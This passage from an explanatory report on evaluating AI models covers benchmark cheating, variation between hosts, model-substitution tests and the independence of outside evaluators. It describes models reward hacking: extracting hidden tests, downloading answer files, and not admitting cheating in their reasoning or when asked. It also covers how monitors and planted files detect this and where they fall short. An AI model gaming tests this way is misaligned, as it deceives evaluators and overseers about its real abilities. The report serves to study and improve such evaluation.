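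METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol extracted information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it found source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

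| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes three times and fails three times without cheating, and passes the other four times by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. The task's length could therefore be above, at or below the model's time horizon.

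None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could in Cursor's study. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on those it can't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

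METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The highest, 270 hours, is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. It is also implausible, because METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The 11.3-hour figure depends on how METR scored the cheating, so it needs that caveat when quoted as Sol's time horizon.

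### Which models cheat most?

On 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, the AI safety company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates in its new Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
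|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's benchmark, in which each scenario gives the agent a task and forbids a particular action, such as stealing a password or attacking a computer outside the permitted range. In some scenarios the agent can finish the task without breaking the rule, while in others it can't. Beam, the model in the report, broke the rules in none of five attempts at a hacking exercise when it could finish within them, but in four of five when it couldn't.

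A model's overall rate therefore depends on how many scenarios offer an honest solution and on how Gray Swan combines their results. Beam's report covers eight scenarios, seven with five attempts each and one with 44. Beam crossed the line in 17 of the 79 attempts, or 22%, but the average of its eight scenario rates is 29%.

Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate in any one scenario. A model that cheats 45% of the time has a 5% chance of not cheating in any of the five. The number of attempts may vary across the tracker's 25 scenarios, but chance can hardly explain a difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8%. Still, these rates don't measure how much of a model's score on another benchmark is undeserved, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% doesn't mean that it cheated on 62.8% of the tasks in its launch table.

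In October 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released another ranking, CheatBench, which measures how often models take shortcuts such as looking for an answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate, and 39% for the runner-up, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Grok cheated 78% of the time, and Gemini and DeepSeek 75%. In both rankings, Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok or Gemini, but its rate is almost three times as high on CheatBench. Any OpenAI model on CheatBench must have had a rate of at least 39%, although Gray Swan later put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%.

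Instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes control its cheating. METR likewise believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task influence the rate. Cheating could therefore affect a developer's score and an outsider's by different amounts, even if both tested the same model on the same tasks.

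### What closer checks can find

Reading the transcripts is the most direct way to find reward hacking, because they show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. Reading them by hand takes too long for a large test, so evaluators often use a language model. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, used a language model to examine all 1,300 runs and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0, and the first suspicious action scores about 0.3. A score of at least 0.85 means the submitted work deliberately bypasses the tests. The reported cheating rate depends on the score at which the evaluator starts to count a run as cheating.

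Reading a model's private reasoning can help detect cheating, but it isn't enough by itself. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed more than a quarter of them.

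Sometimes the transcript leaves little doubt that an agent passed by using an exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the exact test file for its task and asked for the text verbatim. The expected values then appeared in its solution. The paper also includes unearned passes with no evidence of an exploit. For instance, the agent might have done incomplete work that the tests happened to accept. Neither kind of pass shows that the model can do the task, so an evaluator measuring capability should discount both.

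Transcripts are much less useful for detecting memorised answers. An agent that remembers a fix can open the right file, make the right change and appear highly skilled. OpenAI caught GPT-5.2 doing this because the model's reasoning happened to mention the release notes.

Another way to detect cheating is to plant forbidden files and record whether the agent opens them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds such files to Terminal-Bench tasks, including the tests that will be used to grade the agent's work. Every recorded hack involves access to a forbidden file, which avoids arguments about what the agent intended. But the benchmark doesn't count other kinds of cheating, so the measured rate is a lower bound.

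Fresh tasks, written after the model finished training, are the best remedy for memorised answers. They don't help if the agent can find the solution online during the evaluation, and the tests used to grade them may be no better than those for older tasks. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory, but about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Users have also had less time to find faults in new tasks.

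Held-out tests protect against training on the answers, as long as nobody with access leaks them. SWE-bench Verified doesn't have this protection because its tests, though hidden from the agent during a run, are public on the internet. Even when tests are kept secret from the public, an agent can still reach them if the evaluator's software is insecure, as METR found with Sol. Secrecy also makes defects harder to find. Outsiders can check the flawed Pylint test because it is public, but they would have to rely on the test host to find the same flaw in a held-out test.

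## What changes when someone else hosts the model?

An evaluator can test an open-weight model on the developer's servers or another company's, or download the parameters (weights) and run the model on its own hardware. Scores can differ widely between hosts offering the same model under the same name. In one experiment, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and less than 40% with others.

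### One request, from the harness to the host and back

Suppose an open-weight model is working on the kernS repair through an outside host. At each turn, the harness sends the host the conversation so far, along with settings such as reasoning effort, temperature and maximum reply length.

The request may pass through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many hosts through one interface. Settings can fail to reach the host correctly. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The host may also refuse the request because of a rate limit, which caps how many requests it accepts in a short time.

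If the host accepts the request, it formats the conversation as a single text using the chat template, a set of rules that comes with the weights. The template puts markers around each message, and the last marker shows that the model's reply comes next. If the host leaves out that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The host then runs the model on this text. Many developers release each weight as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. To save memory and answer faster, a host can round the weights to 8 bits or to 4, which allow only 16 values. This is called quantization, and it slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. The model will usually still choose the same token, but one different choice early in a reply can change the rest of it. A 4-bit model isn't always a degraded copy, though. According to Artificial Analysis'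 *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, 4 bits is the native precision for a large part of gpt-oss-120b.

A big model doesn't fit on one processor, so the host divides it among several. How the host divides it affects the order in which the processors add numbers, and the order can change the total because they round after each addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Epoch AI says that different ways of dividing a model have a measurable but small effect on scores.

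Hosts can limit how many tokens a model writes in a reply. Reasoning models can write a great deal before they answer, so they may reach the limit while still reasoning and leave no answer to mark. Epoch AI needed a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to evaluate gpt-oss-120b properly on GPQA Diamond, and some hosts allowed less.

Finally, a program called a parser finds the tool call in the model's text and converts it into a command that the harness can run. If the parser is built for a slightly different format, it may discard a valid tool call. In the kernS repair, the harness would then have nothing to run, and the log would make the model look bad at using tools.

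### GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts

Epoch AI tested how much the host matters by running open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and keeping everything else the same. The models were gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels, GLM-4.6, two versions of Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each combination. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

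Scores differed between hosts for every model, sometimes widely. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of 15 hosts, in which GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Random variation between runs can't explain a gap that large, because it gives a four-run average of 80% a standard error of at most 1.4 points. It could explain why one good host scored two or three points above another.

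Most of the range probably comes from missing answers rather than bad ones. If the model gets a share a of the questions right when the host returns a complete reply, and the host fails to return one for a share e, then

score = a(1 − e)

If a model gets 80% of questions right when its answers arrive, a score of 40% means that half the answers never arrived. Epoch AI's list of errors supports this explanation. It includes rate-limit errors from Mancer and empty or truncated replies from both Mancer and AtlasCloud. Retries should have recovered most questions that hit occasional errors. If each request failed independently, a host would have to fail about four out of five requests to lose half the questions. More likely, the errors came in long stretches, or the host returned empty replies that didn't register as errors and so didn't trigger retries.

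For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI reruns failed requests until the errors are gone, except in extreme cases. That rule would have made the range much narrower. Counting errors as failures is reasonable for comparing hosts, because a customer whose request fails gets no answer. But the lowest scores don't measure how well GLM-4.6 can answer science questions.

A host's results can also depend on how an evaluator reaches it. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI queried it directly, but returned rate-limit errors and truncated replies when Epoch AI went through OpenRouter. OpenRouter paid for the credits Epoch AI used on its platform, and had an interest in the results because it sells access to many of these hosts. But Epoch AI kept editorial control and published faults that occurred through OpenRouter.

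Hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6 than at serving Qwen3, which had been available for longer. A new model often needs a new template, a new parser and changes to the software that runs it, and the first versions tend to have bugs that engineers fix over the following weeks. Two models are not much evidence for a general rule, but Epoch AI says it has seen the same pattern with other releases. Independent evaluators want to publish while a model is new, so a low third-party score in the first week may reflect early bugs in a host's setup.

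The interface can affect scores even when the developer hosts the model. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and ChatCompletions, the standard interface that nearly all hosts support. In tau-bench, an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer over many turns. The standard interface could cause such a gap if it loses the model's reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's harness did. Epoch AI ran its own tau-bench experiment on GLM-4.6 rather than MiniMax's model, so the 23-point difference remains a claim by MiniMax, which would like customers to use its interface.

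### A year of comparing gpt-oss hosts

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within days Artificial Analysis had compared the companies hosting it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Over 32 runs per host, the median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Microsoft Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI.

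CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which helps explain its score. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which ignored the reasoning effort setting and ran every request at medium. A Microsoft employee confirmed this. Azure fixed the problem, and by 20 August its score had reached 93.3%. Without the comparison, Azure's customers might have gone on thinking they were using the model at high effort.

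Amazon's Bedrock also fell short outside mathematics. The blogger Durner noted that it was 6.3 points behind the best host on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 points behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions. In his own security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, he sometimes found differences of ten points or more between two combinations of graphics card and software.

These comparisons ranked hosts against one another without a fixed standard. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs from the official weights at the recommended precision. The tests consist of 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 difficult academic questions and 25 questions about very long documents. The index is the average of a host's three test scores, each expressed as a percentage of the reference score. A host counts as equal to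 the reference if the difference is within the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance error on both sides.

For GLM-5.2, Z.ai's newer model, short output limits lowered scores the most. Hosts with the shortest limits got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the main problem was tool calling, where some hosts scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. The hosts that scored below the reference generally produced fewer tokens per task, which suggests the models were stopping early or reasoning less.

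The average can hide a fault that is serious for agents. A host that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would get about 86% overall. Someone building an agent should look at the tool-calling score first.

By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis covered 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. The table gives seven of them, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

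| Host | Accuracy, as a share of the reference | Failed requests | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 12.8% | $0.07 |
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% | $0.12 |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 24.0% | $0.09 |
| Groq | 90% | 4.5% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% | $0.21 |

Accuracy and reliability are separate here. Google Vertex had no failed requests but the lowest accuracy, while DeepInfra failed almost a quarter of its requests but came close to the reference on accuracy. If those failures were not retried and counted as wrong answers, DeepInfra's 98% score would fall to about 74%, below Google Vertex. Price is also a poor guide, since CoreWeave, the cheapest of the 15 hosts, matched the reference.

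The order has also changed since 2025. Amazon was then near the bottom on AIME, and Together was among the six hosts that scored 93.3%. Amazon is now at the top. The two comparisons use different tests, so this doesn't prove Together got worse. But a year-old comparison is little help in choosing a host today. A benchmark score from an outside host needs a date and the host's name.

### Checking hosts against the developer

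Moonshot AI had a commercial reason to worry about bad hosting, because users blamed its models for the hosts' mistakes. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents a free tool that checks companies serving Kimi K2 and focuses on tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends a host the same prompts Moonshot used on its own service, then compares when the model called a tool and what the call contained.

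vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much such a check can uncover. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. An engineer ran the released weights on vLLM and got only 218 valid calls. He found three causes:

- vLLM dropped the setting that adds the marker before the model's reply, so the model often didn't produce a proper reply at all.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template then printed the list's programming notation in the middle of the prompt.
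- The parser rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

Moonshot changed the template, but not the weights, to fix the first two faults, and this also made the third less common. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text.

The repaired version still wasn't equivalent to Moonshot's service. Of the 1,325 tool calls it attempted, 318 were invalid. Sometimes the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from naming any tool that isn't available. The service also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. An agentic score that a developer publishes from its own service may therefore depend partly on software that isn't included in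 the download.

The verifier also measures whether the host's model calls tools on the same prompts as Moonshot's. After the repairs, 82% of vLLM's tool calls were on prompts where Moonshot's service had also called a tool, and vLLM called a tool on 85% of the prompts where Moonshot's service did. Perfect agreement isn't realistic, because the model's replies are partly random. Even Moonshot's own standard and "Turbo" services differed slightly, making 1,286 and 1,301 calls.

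Moonshot has since released a broader tool with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange scores users reported to incorrect randomness settings, so the tool first checks whether a host enforces the correct ones. It then tests the model on reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, long mathematical reasoning, tool calling and software repair. The long mathematics problems are meant to catch quantization damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. A complete check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot does not share the software-repair test because it depends on a special test environment.

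Both tools use Moonshot's service as the standard, and Moonshot competes with the hosts it is checking. Passing shows that a host can imitate Moonshot's service, which is useful for customers but doesn't independently confirm Moonshot's benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis's reference copy is better for confirming those scores because Moonshot doesn't run it.

### Is it really the same model?

A benchmark can show that a hosted model performs worse than it should, but a host could substitute a cheaper model that gets a similar score. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that compare a host's outputs with those of the genuine model.

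Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from the host and from a reference copy. They count how many positions in two replies have the same token, and compare replies within each group and between the groups. If k(z, z′) is the number of matching positions, P the reference and Q the host, the distance between them is

average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

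Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference says "yes" half the time while the host says it 90% of the time. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.5, two from the host with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.32. It would be zero if both said "yes" equally often. Because real samples rarely give exactly zero, the researchers work out how large a distance chance alone would produce and flag the host only if the measured distance is larger.

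The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median power was 77.4% across changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, which are nearly identical in practice.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect less than one failure by chance. Every Perplexity service failed, and one was as far from the genuine Llama as GPT-3.5 was. That service's replies were less varied than the genuine model's, so Perplexity may have changed how the model chose its words rather than the model itself. The paper discloses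 that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Azure and DeepInfra also passed every test, and the code is public, so others could repeat the check.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a host is serving the genuine model, using just one reply per prompt from the host. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt from a reference copy of the model, ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are to that copy, and notes where the host's reply falls. If the host serves the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Across 100 prompts, too many replies near the top, bottom or middle would reveal a different model. The prompts look like ordinary customers' questions, so a dishonest host would find it hard to recognise the test and switch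 to the real model for it.

Zhu and colleagues also considered hosts that replace the model for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every share of replaced requests, from none to all. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models rounded to 4 bits, but only 0.049 for two of the three models rounded to 8 bits. They had set the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the test was no better than guessing for those two.

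A difference also isn't necessarily harmful. When Zhu and colleagues ran the older test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it flagged the service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space cut the detection rate to about 21%. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the change in coding accuracy.

These tests are also poor at finding the faults that mattered most in Epoch AI's experiment. Zhu and colleagues cut replies off after 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues after 50 or 250, so a host that limits replies to 32,000 tokens would pass. A benchmark with long answers will reveal that limit but may miss a subtle substitution, so a careful evaluator would use both kinds of test.

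An auditor can check a host more exactly if the host cooperates. A host uses random numbers to choose each token, and a starting value called a seed determines those numbers. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns of replies from checks in which the auditor and host share the seed. With the same seed, the auditor can check the host's choices directly instead of collecting many replies. Epoch AI points out that not all hosts let customers set the seed, and that the auditor also has to know what software the host uses.

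### Reflection 70B

A case from September 2024 shows what outsiders can learn about a model when its weights are public. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-weight model. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, modified using training data from Sahil Chaudhary's company Glaive. The published scores put it ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several tests.

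Within days, Artificial Analysis tested the released weights on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that they did worse than the original Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed, and the testers couldn't see which model was running. Some users suspected it was Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied.

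Shumer apologised the following week, and Chaudhary admitted he hadn't yet been able to reproduce the scores. In an October post-mortem, Chaudhary conceded that they should have tested the release properly before making such claims. He also said a bug in his evaluation code had inflated two of the mathematics scores, one by about nine points.

If only the private version had been available, testing it would have partly confirmed the claims. Outsiders found the problem quickly because they could download the weights and run the tests themselves. But the first bad results could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty upload or a badly configured host.

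### How CAISI runs Chinese models

Evaluators can remove the developer from a test most thoroughly by running the weights themselves, as CAISI does with Chinese open-weight models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI therefore had evidence that the censorship it found was part of the models rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods.

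CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was serving the model correctly. It then ran tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including PortBench, a private benchmark in which an agent rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, but on PortBench V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

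V4 Pro's low score on PortBench is more likely to reflect the model, or possibly CAISI's harness, than the host. Reproducing the GPQA result doesn't rule out a hosting problem, because GPQA doesn't use tools, and the Kimi K2 case shows that tool calling can fail when the weights are fine. But V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, only five points behind Opus 4.6, and it couldn't have done so if most of its tool calls had failed. It also did badly on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

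CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail about hosting. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one. To check that the lower precision did not significantly hurt performance, CAISI compared its scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 with Z.ai's, and they matched. It also needed a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Even an evaluator that runs a model on its own servers may therefore need the developer's instructions to get the model's best performance.

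CAISI ran the model itself, so Z.ai couldn't change the weights during the evaluation, and anyone who downloads the same files can repeat the work later. That wasn't possible with o3, because customers never got its December version. CAISI could also use PortBench without sending the questions to a Chinese developer's servers. Evaluators also use outside hosts partly for privacy, since Epoch AI says that developers' own services often offer weaker guarantees about data security.

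But self-hosting doesn't remove answers the model has memorised, and it doesn't necessarily show what customers experience. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially for safeguards, because a service can add them around the model.

These advantages begin only when the developer releases the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, before its planned open-weight release. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cybersecurity tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on 41 tasks from one benchmark and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

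### Closed models on a cloud platform

Closed models such as Astra also run on cloud companies' machines, and CAISI used cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for comparison with GLM-5.2. This gives an evaluator much less than a download does, even though it looks like independent hosting.

The evaluator still can't inspect the weights or keep a copy, so it lacks the reference copy that both Zhu and colleagues' test and Artificial Analysis's index require. The cloud company may know more about what it is running, but outsiders have to trust what it and the developer say. The evaluator also has to send its questions to the cloud company, so whether they stay secret from the developer depends on the agreement between those two companies.

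Gao and colleagues' method can still detect differences between versions, because it needs only samples of text. An evaluator could compare Astra on Azure with Astra on OpenAI's own service, or compare either with samples from a month earlier. If the replies differ, something has changed, but the test can't show which version produced the launch-day score. If the replies match, both versions could still differ from the model OpenAI tested before launch.

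Developers can also give evaluators model versions that customers can't buy. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. Other evaluators can't repeat these tests unless the developers give them the same access.

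## How independent are the outside evaluators?

CAISI could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without their usual safeguards only because the two companies cooperated. An evaluator may hesitate to publish a result that would annoy a developer if it relies on that developer for access or funding, or if the developer has a right to read the report first. So "independent" can mean several things, and few evaluators are independent in every sense.

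### Money, access, questions and publication

Money is the most familiar concern. An evaluator that earns fees from developers could lose customers by giving them low scores.

Access affects evaluators' independence because a closed model runs only where its developer allows. Before release, the developer chooses who can test the model, which version they get and for how long, and it can choose someone else next time.

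A developer that has seen the test questions can train a model on them, or use them to pick the version that scores best.

Finally, someone has to decide what to publish, and a developer with a say in this could keep bad results from appearing.

The table compares the usual practice of six evaluators.

| | Who pays | Access to closed models | Who holds the questions | Who decides on publication |
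|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly donors, plus some clients, including OpenAI | Mostly the public interface | Many are public; OpenAI has most of FrontierMath | Epoch AI |
| ARC Prize | Donors | Public interface, sometimes early access | ARC Prize, but semi-private puzzles pass through developers' servers | ARC Prize |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers | Public interface, sometimes early access | Many are public | Artificial Analysis |
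| METR | Donors; developers have given computing credits | Early access and embedded staff | Mostly METR | METR, but developers can redact confidential details |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Early access under voluntary agreements | The institute, plus public tests | The institute |
| LMArena | Investors and customers, including AI developers | Public interface, or developers submit models | Users, who write their own prompts | LMArena, but developers could withhold private variants |

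None of the six is independent in all four respects. Epoch AI pays for its benchmarking mainly with philanthropic grants and donations, but it also accepts commissioned work on particular benchmarks. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it hardly needs developers' money, but it still needs their permission. Artificial Analysis and LMArena, by contrast, sell services to the industry they rank but can test most released models without asking permission.

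An evaluator's independence can also vary from one evaluation to another. ARC Prize controls its own puzzles and leaderboard, but it tested the December version of o3 at levels of computation that OpenAI chose.

### Three forms of access

An evaluator that uses the public interface pays for the model like any other customer. The developer can't easily prevent the test or influence what the evaluator publishes, and other people can repeat the test. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a database that often includes a new model's results on the day of release. For most tests, Epoch AI also publishes code very close to what it ran, along with the prompt, answer and score for each question, so readers who doubt a score can look at the answers.

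A customer can't turn off a model's safeguards or test a version that the developer never released, and usually sees only a summary of the model's private reasoning.

Some evaluators get access before release, under an agreement with the developer. The US government signed its first such agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to both companies' major new models before and after release. The British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June and shared the results with its American counterpart.

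Early access can give evaluators models and information that customers don't get. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' private reasoning and reviewed unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. This is a reasonable compromise, although a company could still weaken an unfavourable conclusion by keeping the evidence for it private.

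The developer may also change the model between the early test and the release. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the center's warning that it couldn't reliably judge the launch version's dangerous abilities without testing the final model and doing its own fine-tuning (further training).

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems and the people who built the model. Of the three types of evaluator, only this one could find out how many versions a developer tested before it chose one, or which results it left out of the launch table. An embedded evaluator is also the most dependent on the developer, which can revoke its access.

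### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access.

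Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord promises much less than employee-like access.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

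Under that agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

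Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is at the top of three levels of access the company is developing. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those at the bottom see less, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore can't tell from an announcement that an evaluator is "working with Anthropic" whether it could publish a result the company disliked.

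Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expectations for independent evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the spirit of these expectations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to protect the partnership.

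OpenAI started its programme later, after a dispute. In October, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were already afraid to.

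On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
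- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

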